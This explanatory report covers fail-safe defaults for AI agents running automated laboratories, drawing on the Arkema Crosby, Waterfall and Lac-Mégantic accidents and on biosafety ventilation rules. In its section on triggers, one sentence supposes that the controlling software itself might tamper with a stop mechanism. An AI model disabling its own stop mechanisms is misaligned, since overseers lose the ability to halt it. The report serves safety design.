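# Fail-safe defaults for AI systems running automated laboratories

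## What a fail-safe default is and when stopping is not safe

In an automated laboratory, machines carry out the physical steps of experiments under software control. Robot arms move samples, pumps dispense liquids, ovens heat and instruments measure. In a self-driving laboratory, the software also chooses the next experiment from earlier results, and in a cloud laboratory, customers order experiments remotely. Many of these laboratories run overnight with nobody present. A fail-safe default is what such a system does without instruction when a fault occurs or it loses contact with the people in charge. Engineers choose it to reach or keep a safe state, the condition of equipment and materials in which harm is least likely.

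Most machines are safe when they are off. Choosing a safe state for a laboratory is harder, because much of what it contains is safe only while something keeps running.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle of a self-driving laboratory: the software represents what is known so far, selects an experiment, turns it into a protocol that machines can execute, analyses the resulting data, updates its model and begins again. The software running this cycle is increasingly an agent, an AI model that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. A wrong command from an agent to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Laboratories in some fields have handed over much more control than those in others. *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from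 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (an "AI scientist") and places most bioprocess automation at levels 1 and 2, with people still closely involved.

### The layers, and what survives when one of them fails

An AI agent's plan passes through several layers of software and hardware before a pump turns, and these layers can fail separately. The AI planner is at the top and often runs on a cloud provider's computers. Below it, scheduling software decides which instrument runs which step and when; *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) names MADSci and ChemOS 2.0 as examples. Device drivers then translate each step into commands that a particular instrument accepts. Drivers take a lot of work to build. One laboratory's scheduling software, AlabOS, manages 28 devices of 16 types, and according to *LAP* (2026) each type needs a hand-coded adapter. The next layer is firmware, the program stored in the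 instrument itself, which runs the motor or heater. The bottom layer consists of hard-wired safety devices, such as relays, thermal cut-outs, door switches and brakes, which work without any program. Engineers call any software or hardware that sends commands to the instruments a controller, so the word can refer to more than one of these layers.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent choose only from a catalogue of named commands. Before a command reaches the hardware, the software checks that the command exists and that its inputs have the right type and range. A driver that engineers have reviewed then performs the movement, and the agent cannot rewrite that driver during a run. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not guarantee that every possible command is safe, and that safety also depends on interlocks, laboratory procedures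 and human approval.

If the planner crashes or loses its internet connection, the scheduler can still finish the steps it already holds. PUDA's messaging system can retain commands in durable queues, so an instruction may remain queued after the agent that issued it has stopped. If the scheduler also fails, no new steps arrive, but drivers and firmware typically continue with the last instruction they received, so the oven holds its temperature and the stirrer keeps stirring. If the computer that runs the drivers freezes, only the firmware is left, and a pump with no instruction to stop may keep pumping. If the firmware fails too, only the hard-wired devices remain.

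Safety mechanisms therefore belong at the lowest level of the system, where they don't depend on any layer above them. *Physical AI* (2026) places the safety loop on the device, coordination at the site and long-range reasoning in the cloud, even when several laboratories share work. *Safe-SDL* (2026) likewise proposes a final safety layer on dedicated hardware, independent of the software above it.

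*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) explains that when a connection times out, simple control scripts cannot determine whether the last command ran fully, partly or not at all. Without rules for that case, they tend either to abort in a way that cannot be recovered from or to continue unsafely. A default that relies on the last command sent can therefore be wrong about the state of the lab. It needs sensor readings or a response that is safe in all three cases.

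### Devices that bring a machine to a stop

A fail-safe design goes to its safe state when something breaks, while a fail-operational design keeps running a function that would be dangerous to stop. Fail-operational design is more expensive because it needs spare equipment, spare power and a reliable way to switch to them.

An interlock blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* guidance for its researchers gives the usual example, in which opening the gate in the fence around a robot stops the robot.

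A watchdog timer triggers a preset response if it stops receiving a regular signal, called a heartbeat, from the system it monitors. *NeoRacer* (2026) describes a small self-driving race car for teaching that has a simple watchdog. Commands from the main computer serve as the heartbeat, and a chip on the car halts it if they stop arriving for any reason, such as a crashed program or a frozen operating system.

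Laboratories use the same idea. *Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (Karl, Diouf and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of Basel that traps single charged molecules and runs unsupervised for long periods. Watchdog timers run alongside many of its routines. If a routine stalls, or fails several times in a row, the system suspends the whole experiment in a controlled way. Automation allowed about ten times as many experimental cycles as manual operation. But these watchdogs are programs, so they can fail along with the computer they run on, whereas the race car's timer is in firmware, one layer below the computer it monitors. Neither kind of watchdog can detect bad commands, because an agent that steadily issues wrong instructions still sends its heartbeat signal on time.

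A dead-man switch triggers a stop unless a person keeps showing that they are present. Train drivers have used such devices for generations, with mixed results. Industrial robots have a similar device, called an enabling device. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes it as a switch with three positions. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. Either letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, which makes sense because a frightened worker may do either.

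An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine at once, overriding its other commands. It is the most familiar safety device in a workshop, but among the least useful in an unattended laboratory, because nobody is there to press it. Even in a staffed factory, it counts as a "complementary protective measure" under the rules, rather than a primary means of reducing risk, according to Motor Control Warehouse, a supplier of motor controls.

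Equipment that acts on its own is therefore important. O'Reilly's *Automated Shut-down Systems* describes the instruments and wiring that shut down laboratory units and pilot plants when a given condition occurs. A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and actuators, separate from normal control, that brings a process to a safe state. "Stop mechanism" here means anything that halts the system, whether an emergency stop, interlock, watchdog, dead-man switch or power cut-off.

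### Three ways to stop, and one way to wire it

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which differ in how they affect a machine's motors.

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop because nothing controls the machine as it comes to rest. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it. On one family of industrial robots, the motors stop the arm and the power goes off after about one second, according to ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on and the robot can hold its place on its path, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*.

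Published guidance on category 2 stops appears inconsistent. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, rules them out for stopping in the event of danger and reserves them for changes of operating mode. OSHA describes a category 2 stop that takes effect when a worker walks into a robot's space, which sounds like danger. The two are easier to reconcile because OSHA's example includes a backup. Sensors stay active while the robot stands still under power, and any movement in the space triggers an immediate stop much like an emergency stop. This backup makes it tolerable to leave the power on.

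How the stop command reaches the machine is a separate issue. If the machine stops only when it receives a signal, a cut cable, flat battery or crashed computer leaves it running with no way to stop it, and people may not notice the fault until they need to stop the machine. In a "de-energise to trip" design, the machine runs only while it receives a continuous signal or current, so a cut cable stops it.

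*OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a research vehicle that drives itself around a university campus and has both arrangements. The experimenter holds a trigger throughout every run, and letting go makes a relay cut power to the drive motor without involving any software. The motor's brake engages when there is no current, so a dead battery also stops the car. The vehicle also has a gentler emergency stop, which sends a message over the network to the control board and works only while the low-level electronics still function.

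De-energise to trip causes unwanted stops when a connector is loose or power dips briefly, and people who suffer too many of them are tempted to defeat the device. The more serious limitation is that the scheme assumes the machine is safe without power.

### Three triggers

Three events above all can leave an automated laboratory to its defaults.

An AI system may be unable to reach its supervisors because nobody answers the phone, the network is down, or the one person who understands the experiment is on a plane. The laboratory may still be working normally, and an abrupt halt may do more harm than finishing the current step and holding there. But the system has lost its only source of outside judgement, so the case for starting anything new is weak.

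Containment, the barriers, airflow and waste treatment that keep hazardous material inside a laboratory, may fail. In biology, containment is part of biosafety, the work of preventing accidental exposure or release. Stopping the robots does little about material that has already escaped, and some of the equipment that limits the damage, especially fans, has to keep running.

A worker impatient with false alarms, an intruder, or conceivably the controlling software itself may also have tampered with the stop mechanism. Tampering aimed at theft or deliberate misuse is a biosecurity problem. A de-energise-to-trip design still stops the system if a wire is cut, but not if a false "all is well" signal keeps the circuit energised. The system then has to rely on another means of stopping, if it has one that the tampering has not affected.

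Designers of self-driving laboratories have begun to write defaults for cases their models do not cover. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a design, not yet tested, that includes heartbeat signals and human oversight. It requires "safe termination" when sensors fail completely or an unknown reaction begins, though the safe way to terminate depends on what is in the room.

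### Four things that are safe in different ways

A robot arm does harm by moving, so its safe state is stillness, and cutting the power is usually close to right. But an electric arm can sag or drop its load when it loses power, and OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm can drop onto a worker when a line bursts. The University of Illinois guidance calls for brakes that prevent sudden drops during a power loss, and for designs that do not restart by themselves when the power returns.

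A freezer, by contrast, is safe while it runs. If it loses power, a full freezer warms slowly while closed, which gives people or a backup supply time to act. The default should be to keep cooling, and failing that to keep the door shut and raise an alarm. A robot that enters its own safe state by halting halfway through a transfer makes the freezer unsafe if the door is open.

In a ventilated containment room, the fans are part of the barrier. They draw air in from the corridor and push it out through filters, so that a leak flows inwards. If all the fans stop, the inward flow ends, as has happened in real power cuts. If only the exhaust fan stops while the supply fan keeps running, air may flow outwards, which is worse. The safe state is a particular combination of equipment on and off, so the room needs a fail-operational exhaust and an interlock that shuts the supply down if the exhaust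 fails.

A heat-producing reaction is the hardest of the four to stop safely. Closing the feed valve stops more material from going in, but what is already in the vessel keeps reacting, so cooling and often stirring must continue until the reaction has finished. If heat builds up faster than it can escape, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up, producing still more heat. Chemists call this thermal runaway. A category 0 stop applied to everything at once, including the cooling pump, could cause it.

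### Crosby, Texas, 2017

The Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, near Houston, had to keep some of its products cold to prevent a runaway reaction. The plant made organic peroxides, unstable compounds that plastics manufacturers use to start reactions. They decompose all the time, slowly when cold, and give off heat as they do so. Above a certain temperature, which ranged from −5 to 45 °C across the refrigerated products at Crosby, this heat makes them decompose faster and faster. Arkema stored these products in seven cold warehouses at about −18 to −29 °C.

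Arkema had planned for a loss of refrigeration at its Crosby plant. Each warehouse had at least two cooling systems, backed up by diesel generators, then a tank of liquid nitrogen that workers could pipe into the buildings, then refrigerated truck trailers. Hurricane Harvey disabled nearly all of these safeguards in about two days. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the order of events in *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018).

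| Time | What the plant lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 27 August | Cooling in six of the seven warehouses, one after another | Workers switched off the power before water reached the electrical equipment |
| Sunday | The generator that backed up three of those warehouses | Workers took it offline as the water reached it |
| Monday, about 2 am | Mains power to the whole site | The main transformers flooded |
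| Monday, before 5 am | One of the two generators that had just started | Floodwater |
| Monday, about 5 am | The last generator, and with it the seventh warehouse | Workers shut it down ahead of the water |
| Monday morning | Liquid nitrogen cooling | Water covered the pipe connection, which a supervisor had raised by a foot the day before |
| Monday morning | Forklifts and the trucks that moved the trailers | Water in their electrical parts |
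| By Tuesday | Cooling, in all likelihood, in three trailers that nobody could move to higher ground | Floodwater |

In the first entry, a crew of twelve had stayed behind to ride out the storm, and they cut the power deliberately because live transformers in rising water can electrocute people. Shutting off the power made the electrical equipment safe but started the accident with the peroxides. The crew knew this and moved the stock from building to building and then into trailers, carrying the last 2,160 or so containers by hand and finishing by flashlight around midnight on Monday. By then nine trailers held more than 350,000 pounds (about 160 tonnes) of peroxide.

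The plant had several layers of protection that were independent on paper, but a flood could disable them all, which the CSB calls a common mode of failure. Arkema had not documented flooding as a risk in its hazard analysis of the warehouses, although its insurer had identified it in a 2016 report. Long-serving employees could not remember more than two feet of water on the site, but Harvey brought more than five in places. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* records a later recommendation that the company ensure critical safeguards, "such as backup power", work as intended during hurricanes and floods.

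Emergency responders took the crew off on Tuesday and evacuated about 205 residents from within 1.5 miles of the plant. The residents could not go home for about a week. From then on, everyone supervised the trailers from a distance, and did it badly. Six trailers transmitted the temperature of the air inside but not of the peroxide, and the other three transmitted nothing. Shortly before midnight on Wednesday, police officers drove through a white cloud on the highway beside the plant. The available readings showed no sudden rise and two firefighters sent to look found no sign of decomposition, so officials attributed the cloud to the weather and reopened the road. It had probably come from a trailer that could not send data. In all, 21 emergency responders went to hospital for evaluation after exposure to the smoke.

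That trailer caught fire at around 2 am on Thursday 31 August, and the two others stranded in the water burned on Friday. The remaining six were on higher ground. Some were perhaps still cooling, but at least one was leaking warm material, and no one could safely open them to check. The responders had no way left to keep the peroxides cold, so rather than wait for the six trailers to ignite, they burned them with incendiary devices on Sunday 3 September.

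## Dead-man devices on trains: Waterfall 2003 and Lac-Mégantic 2013

Dead-man devices are meant to stop a train if its driver collapses. Without one, the train keeps going, often with the power on, and the passengers may not know that anything is wrong. An older set of Transport Canada rules defines a "safety control" as a device that automatically starts the brakes if the locomotive's operator becomes incapacitated. The simplest kind is a spring-loaded handle or pedal that the driver holds in position. If the driver lets go, the spring pushes it back, the power cuts out and the brakes come on.

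Such a device detects only force, so anything that presses with about the right force will keep the train running. Many trains therefore carry a second device with a timer, called a vigilance control. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, an investigation of a 2003 accident in New South Wales, Australia, describes its usual cycle. If the driver does nothing for a set period, the device shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and finally makes a "penalty" brake application, an automatic stop that the driver cannot simply cancel. The driver can restart the cycle at any point before the brakes come on, usually by pressing a button. On a "task-linked" system, ordinary driving actions, such as moving the power or brake handle, also restart it. A "speed-sensitive" system waits for less time when the train is going faster.

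### How long the timer should run

In January 2003, according to the NSW Ministry of Transport, only task-linked, speed-sensitive systems could complete the whole cycle in less than 60 seconds. Sydney's Double Deck Inter City trains had such a system. A train at 117 km/h covers almost two kilometres in a minute.

Suppose the device waits T seconds after the driver's last response and then gives warnings for W seconds before braking. If the driver collapses, the brakes come on after T + W seconds at worst, when the driver has just responded, and after W seconds if the warning light has just appeared. The average delay is about T/2 + W, so shortening the wait from 60 seconds to 20 saves 20 seconds on average and 40 in the worst case.

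The drawback of a shorter wait is more prompts. Where the driver has no reason to touch the controls, a 60-second wait produces about 60 prompts an hour and a 20-second wait about 180. Suppose, for illustration, that a healthy and alert driver misses one prompt in 10,000. Over eight-hour shifts of such driving, the 60-second wait would cause a false stop about once every 21 shifts and the 20-second wait about once every seven. False stops delay trains and give drivers and managers a reason to dislike the device.

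Frequent prompts also make each response weaker evidence that the driver is alert. Someone who presses a button 180 times an hour soon does it without thinking, and may keep doing it while too drowsy to notice a signal. A very short timer that is good at detecting a collapsed driver can therefore often miss one who is half asleep. Task-linking eases the problem because a short timer then produces few extra prompts while the driver is busy. It helps least on long, uneventful stretches, where drowsiness is most likely.

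The NSW Ministry of Transport warned that a train could reach overturning speed in less time than even the shortest vigilance cycle. It concluded that a vigilance control could not be a completely reliable substitute or back-up for a dead-man device.

### Waterfall, New South Wales, 2003

At about 7.13 am on 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, carrying 47 passengers, a driver at the front and a guard at the back. Soon after clearing the platform, it went to full power and stayed there on a downhill stretch where drivers normally coast and brake. Less than 90 seconds after leaving the station, it entered a left-hand curve at about 117 km/h. The speed limit on the curve was 60 km/h, and the train would overturn at about 110 km/h. It rolled onto its side and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died, and Railway Gazette reported 42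 injured, which is everyone else on board.

The state government set up a Special Commission of Inquiry under Peter McInerney. According to an archive summary by Research Data Australia, the Commission's main conclusions were that the driver had a sudden cardiac arrest and that the static weight of his legs then kept the dead-man pedal in the set position. The Ministry's investigators, whose report came out alongside the Commission's, were slightly more cautious about the medical cause but agreed about the pedal.

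The train was a Tangara, a model in service since 1988. Its driver could hold either a twist-grip on the power handle or a foot pedal. The pedal worked like the three-position enabling device on an industrial robot. The train could run only with the pedal in the middle position, and pressing too lightly or too hard cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. This should stop the train if the driver slips off the pedal or slumps heavily onto it, but not if the driver's limp legs happen to press with a force in between.

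Investigators measured that middle range on the wrecked train and five others. Setting the pedal took between 84 and 96 newtons, but holding it in place took much less. It released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, about the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kilogram object. The specification gave no minimum for this release force. A light pedal is more comfortable for a healthy driver, and some drivers had already complained of strain injuries from the dead-man system, but an unconscious driver can also hold it down more easily.

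The investigators then recruited three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight (about 118 kg) and asked them to feign incapacity, first in a simulator and then in a non-driving cab of a moving train. They found that someone weighing more than 110 kg, with both feet well forward on the pedal, could hold it in place with the weight of their legs alone. A person of the driver's build could also do it with one foot and the legs crossed.

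The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, one of its instructors warned in a memo that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. In December 1990 the manufacturer replied that it could not reproduce the effect. Three months later it conceded that the effect was possible in theory for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters and risk assessments followed over the next 12 years, but nobody corrected the fault. Railway Gazette reported that McInerney found managers had filed the warnings and forgotten them, and had also disregarded an incident with a very similar pedal in the neighbouring state of Victoria. McInerney's *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident Final Report* (2005) includes a review by a panel of safety experts, who found major deficiencies in how State Rail identified hazards and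 assessed risks.

Routine testing could not have found the fault. Drivers checked the system's basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until an indicator light came on. After the accident, the dead-man components from the wrecked train also passed their functional tests. These tests showed that the pedal worked when a conscious person used it, but none of them checked whether it would release under an unconscious one.

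### Why the guard did not stop the train

State Rail counted the guard as a second defence against a driver's collapse. The guard had an emergency brake in his compartment and could call the driver on an intercom or signal with a bell. He did none of these. He later said he had not realised the train was out of control until it failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

The NSW Ministry of Transport gave several reasons, mostly tentative, why the guard did not intervene. Speeding was common there, with at least 37 per cent of trains that January exceeding the limit on the straight before the curve, so a fast run would not have felt unusual. The guard knew the driver as a careful man, and was probably very tired himself. Guards had no training in recognising a runaway train or deciding when to override a driver, and some were reluctant to challenge drivers. They were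 also expected to try the intercom or bell first, and the train overturned only about 70 seconds after going to full power.

The guard and the pedal were therefore less independent than they looked. State Rail relied on the pedal so heavily that it had not worked out what the guard should do if the pedal failed. A supervisor watching an automated process from another room can be in a similar position, formally responsible for stopping it but with no practice in telling a dangerous run from a merely unusual one.

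### What the inquiry recommended

*Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator, 2018) records what became of the Commission's 177 recommendations, counting sub-parts. Recommendation 31 was that every train should have at least two independent engineering defences against driver incapacity. A pedal and a vigilance control are usefully independent because a limp leg can hold down a pedal but cannot press a button when a light comes on. In January 2004 the government announced that it would fit vigilance devices to the Tangara fleet within a year. A study for the Commission had found that a device like the one on the Double Deck Inter City trains would have slowed the Waterfall train enough to prevent the accident.

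Recommendation 32 went further and called for automatic train protection, equipment that compares a train's speed with the speed the track allows and brakes if the train is going too fast. Because it measures speed, which is what overturns trains, it does not need to establish whether the driver is conscious. It would also protect against an alert driver misreading a sign. It was much more expensive, since the Commission's version required replacing lineside signals across the network and fitting equipment to every train that used the network. In 2018, more than 13 years after the final report, the recommendation was still open. The regulator had accepted an alternative version of the project, with a target date of May 2021.

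The Ministry's investigators also called for urgent work on the pedal, particularly for drivers over 110 kg, and for checks that nothing in the cab could hold down a dead-man device, by accident or on purpose.

### Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, 2013

At Waterfall, the dead-man device indicated that the driver was in control when he was not. The train at Lac-Mégantic was parked for the night, with nobody meant to be in control. The accident began when firefighters switched off its last running engine to reduce the fire risk.

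The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs the night of 5 July 2013 from the locomotive's data recorder and from tests on a similar train. At about 10.50 pm, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train with 72 tank cars of crude oil stopped at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope leading down to the town of Lac-Mégantic. Its engineer, working alone, was leaving it on the main line for another engineer to collect in the morning.

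Three kinds of brake could have held the train. A worker sets the hand brakes by turning a wheel on each car, and they stay on without power or air. The locomotives' independent brakes use compressed air to press the shoes against the wheels, so they hold only while there is enough pressure. The automatic brakes are controlled by the air pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train. When that pressure drops, each car applies its own brakes using air from its own tank.

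The engineer set the independent brakes and seven hand brakes, five on the locomotives, one on a special-purpose caboose and one on a boxcar. He set none on the tank cars. He then released the automatic brakes to test whether the hand brakes would hold, but left the independent brakes on. The train stayed put, mostly because of the independent brakes. He shut down four of the five locomotives and left the first one running, which kept its air compressor going. That locomotive was smoking heavily and dripping oil because of a cheap engine repair eight months earlier. He and a controller agreed to leave the problem until morning, and he took a taxi to a hotel.

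At 11.40 pm someone reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by cutting off the locomotive's fuel, which stopped the engine, and then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions required. The railway had sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives to meet them. The controller on duty knew that no engine was running, but assumed that the hand brakes were holding the train. The firefighters and the foreman left without anyone starting another locomotive. Calling the engineer back would have cut into his mandatory rest and delayed the morning departure.

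With the compressor off, air began to leak from the brake system, as it does on any train. At about 12.06 am the pressure in the brake pipe started to fall by roughly one pound per square inch (psi) a minute, and eight minutes later the pressure in the locomotives' brakes began to fall too. By 12.58 am the pressure in the locomotives' brakes had dropped from about 70 psi to 27, and the train began to roll.

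| Braking force, in pounds | With the engine running | As the train began to roll |
|---|---|---|
| Hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Locomotive air brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | about 146,700 | about 146,700 |

The train ran downhill for about seven miles, reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1.15 am. Sixty-three tank cars left the track and released about six million litres of oil, which caught fire and exploded. Forty-seven people died and about 2,000 had to leave their homes.

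### How many hand brakes, and why nobody noticed

The railway's chart called for at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length, but the Transportation Safety Board (TSB) found that nine would not have been enough either. Without help from any air brakes, the train needed between 18 and 26, depending on how hard the worker turned each brake wheel. (The TSB's plain-language *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* gives 17 to 26.) The engineer had stopped the train with the automatic brakes, which left the brake shoes pressed more tightly when he applied the hand brakes, so 15 to 20 might have been enough that night. His seven were also poorly placed, since a hand brake on one of these locomotives gave about two-thirds of the force of one on a tank car, and one of them gave none because of a faulty valve.

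Setting 18 hand brakes, the lower end of the safe range, would have taken only eight minutes longer than setting seven. In the TSB's trial, a worker needed 9 minutes and 20 seconds to shut down four locomotives and set seven hand brakes, and 17 minutes and 20 seconds to do the same with 18.

The engineer and some of his colleagues had parked trains at Nantes this way before, and it had always worked because a locomotive had always been running. The hand brakes were the backup, but they had never had to hold a train by themselves, and the faulty test hid this. Running a backup alongside the main system does not show that the backup can do the job alone. A laboratory could make the same mistake with a battery supply or a spare exhaust fan if staff test it while the mains supply or the main fan is still carrying most of the load.

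### The safety control that stayed on

Two automatic defences might still have stopped the train, and why they did not is the most useful part of the case for designers of fail-safe defaults.

The automatic brakes follow the de-energise-to-trip principle, with air pressure in place of electric current. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, pressure in the pipe collapses and every car brakes. The valves respond only when pressure falls faster than about 3 psi a minute, so that small, routine changes do not stop the train. At Nantes it fell at about 1 psi a minute, and the pipe lost most of its air without the cars ever braking. Investigators later lowered the pressure on a single car by 80 psi over 75 minutes, and its brakes did not apply either. The threshold prevented false stops but also kept the brakes from responding to a slow and complete failure, and setting the length of a vigilance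 timer involves a similar trade-off.

The other defence was the lead locomotive's reset safety control, a vigilance device that brakes the train if the driver stops responding. On most locomotives, switching off the electrical breakers cuts power to this device, which triggers a penalty brake application. When the firefighters switched off the breakers at Nantes, the penalty brakes did not come on. A previous owner had added the device to the 1979 locomotive after it was built, and the installer had connected it directly to the battery, so it still had power. The TSB concluded that if the penalty brakes had come on at that moment, the train would probably have stayed where it was.

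The TSB tested eight of the railway's locomotives, and on five of them opening the breakers did not apply the brakes. These devices usually braked the train when they lost power, and people had come to expect that fail-safe default. But Canada had no standard for installing the devices and did not require them to behave this way, so maintenance shops had no reason to check.

The engineer had disabled a third defence earlier in the evening by shutting down locomotives by hand. Two of them had an auto-start system, which restarts the engine when brake pressure gets too low. The railway had an instruction to leave such locomotives running, but the engineer did not know about it.

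After the accident, the Board recommended that Canadian railways add physical defences against runaways. It had been warning about runaways since 1996, and Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Recommendation R14-04* (2025) lists more than 120 on main lines since then. The investigation report's examples of defences include wheel chocks, derails (devices that push a runaway off the rails before it gains speed) and a clamp that releases the air from the brake pipe if the train moves. An upgraded reset safety control can sound an alarm at half a mile an hour and then apply the brakes. Like automatic train protection, these defences respond to the train's movement and do not rely on an assumption about its crew.

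The government changed procedures first. In October 2014 it ordered railways to use standardised hand brake charts and to verify that the brakes would hold, according to the TSB. Luczak reports in *Transport Canada Updates Operating, Safety Rules* that later rule changes set performance standards for locomotives with automatic rollaway protection and require workers to confirm with a colleague that they have secured a train.

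### Where a laboratory differs from a train

When the driver of a moving train collapses, braking is almost always the right response, so a railway can build that one default into every cab. There are exceptions, such as a fire in a tunnel. Lac-Mégantic is a partial exception of another kind, because a train stopped on a slope is safe only while something holds it. Even there, enough hand brakes would have held the train indefinitely without power, air or people.

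Many experiments have no equivalent of a train's hand brake. If cooling or an exhaust fan has to keep running, a vigilance timer that shuts everything down after a missed response could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The timer would have to trigger different actions for different equipment.

False stops also do more harm in a laboratory than on a train. An unnecessary stop makes a train late, but in a laboratory it may lose a week's work or leave a reaction half-finished overnight. This is a reason to use a longer timer or a milder first response, such as holding at the end of the current step.

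A missing person also means something different in a laboratory. On a train, a missing driver is an emergency, but an automated laboratory runs overnight so that people can go home. If it required a human response every minute, somebody would have to stay up all night, and staff would probably write a script to answer the prompts. The script would defeat the safeguard, as the weight of the driver's legs did at Waterfall. Direct measurements carry over better. A sensor in the reaction vessel can trigger cooling whether or not a supervisor is awake, much as automatic train protection can slow a train whatever the state of its driver. The sensor has to measure the right thing, though, unlike the thermometers in the trailers at Crosby, which measured the air instead of the chemicals.

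The parallel between trains and laboratories is closest when there is a fire. The firefighters at Nantes followed their instructions and put out the fire by cutting the engine's fuel, but they had no way of knowing that the engine was also holding the train on the hill. Firefighters who cut the power to a smoking instrument in an empty laboratory may likewise not know which pumps, fans and freezers are on the same circuit.

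## High-containment laboratories: failures of power and waste treatment, 2007 to 2019

Firefighters can do the most harm by cutting the power in a high-containment laboratory, where fans help keep dangerous microbes inside the room. Operators of these laboratories have long had to plan for stopping work while keeping the building running. In several accidents between 2007 and 2019, including those that led to the two worst outbreaks, a barrier failed without setting off an alarm.

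### Four levels of containment

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), sorts work with microbes into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, describes the levels in the manual's current, sixth edition.

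| Level | Microbes it is meant for | Main precautions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Those not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Gloves, hand-washing, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| BSL-2 | Those that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, and a safety cabinet for work that could splash or release fine droplets into the air |
| BSL-3 | Those that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Two self-closing doors in a row, air drawn inwards, a safety cabinet for all open work |
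| BSL-4 | Those that cause frequently fatal disease with no vaccine or treatment | A sealed shell with airlocks, separate ventilation, full-body suits with their own air supply, decontamination of all waste before it leaves |

"High containment" means biosafety levels 3 and 4 (BSL-3 and BSL-4), which describe the work rather than the building. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), points out that the containment a laboratory needs can change from day to day with the work. A self-driving laboratory could therefore change the level it needs when it chooses its next experiment, which is one reason to screen proposed experiments before they run.

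At the higher levels, the primary barrier is the safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure in which a worker or robot handles open material. Its own fan and filters keep contaminated air out of the room. The room is the secondary barrier, for anything that gets past the cabinet.

### What a containment room does when a fan stops

A containment room draws air inwards because its exhaust fan removes more air than its supply fan delivers. If the exhaust fan removes 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the supply fan delivers 900, the other 100 enter from the corridor through gaps around the doors, so anything floating in the room drifts towards the exhaust filters. If the supply fan fails, more air comes in through the gaps and the doors may be hard to open, but air still flows inwards. If the exhaust fan fails while the supply fan keeps running, up to 900 cubic metres an hour flow out through the gaps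 into the corridor, as much as nine times the normal inward flow.

The interlock between the two fans has to keep the room from going to positive pressure (a higher pressure than the space around it), according to *Biosafety Ventilation Systems*, an article in the trade magazine *Engineered Systems*.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the manual's fifth edition required that "under failure conditions the airflow will not be reversed". CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run this programme to control the pathogens and toxins they consider most dangerous. The programme's inspection checklist for BSL-3 animal laboratories is more exact: "Laboratory airflow does not reverse at the containment barrier under failure conditions." This wording allows a brief reversal between two rooms inside the barrier. Tradeline's *Getting BSL-3 Labs to Pass Failure Scenario Requirements* (2014)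 reports that the rule had caused trouble for ventilation designers ever since the fifth edition introduced it.

A second US standard, the NIH's design manual for its own laboratories, sets numerical limits for this rule. *Biosafety Laboratory Pressure Control During Failure Modes*, by Bauers and Donovan, quotes the required range as 12.5 to 25 pascals below the pressure of the surroundings, a difference of at most about a four-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The pressure may leave this range for no more than two minutes, and may be positive for no more than 30 seconds. The NIH also repeats the rule that airflow must not reverse, which is hard to reconcile with allowing 30 seconds of positive pressure, since a room at positive pressure pushes air out through any gap. Bauers and Donovan, both engineers, call preventing any reversal "a substantial engineering challenge".

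Thirty seconds is too short for a remote supervisor to answer a message, and an AI planner running in the cloud may have lost its connection in the same power cut. Engineers therefore have to build the response into the fan controls.

Laboratories registered with the Federal Select Agent Program must test and document how their ventilation responds to failures. If there is a spare exhaust fan, the test must show that the system can switch to it without air flowing from the laboratory into clean areas. If there is no spare, the room must go to what the programme calls a "static" condition, in which no air flows out. Operators must also test what happens when the supply and exhaust fans lose power together. The programme's *Policy Statement* on BSL-4 laboratories calls for operators to verify the facility, including its ventilation under failure conditions, before it opens, at least once a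 year, and after major changes or problems. For BSL-3 laboratories, the programme's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* calls for a yearly check of every alarm.

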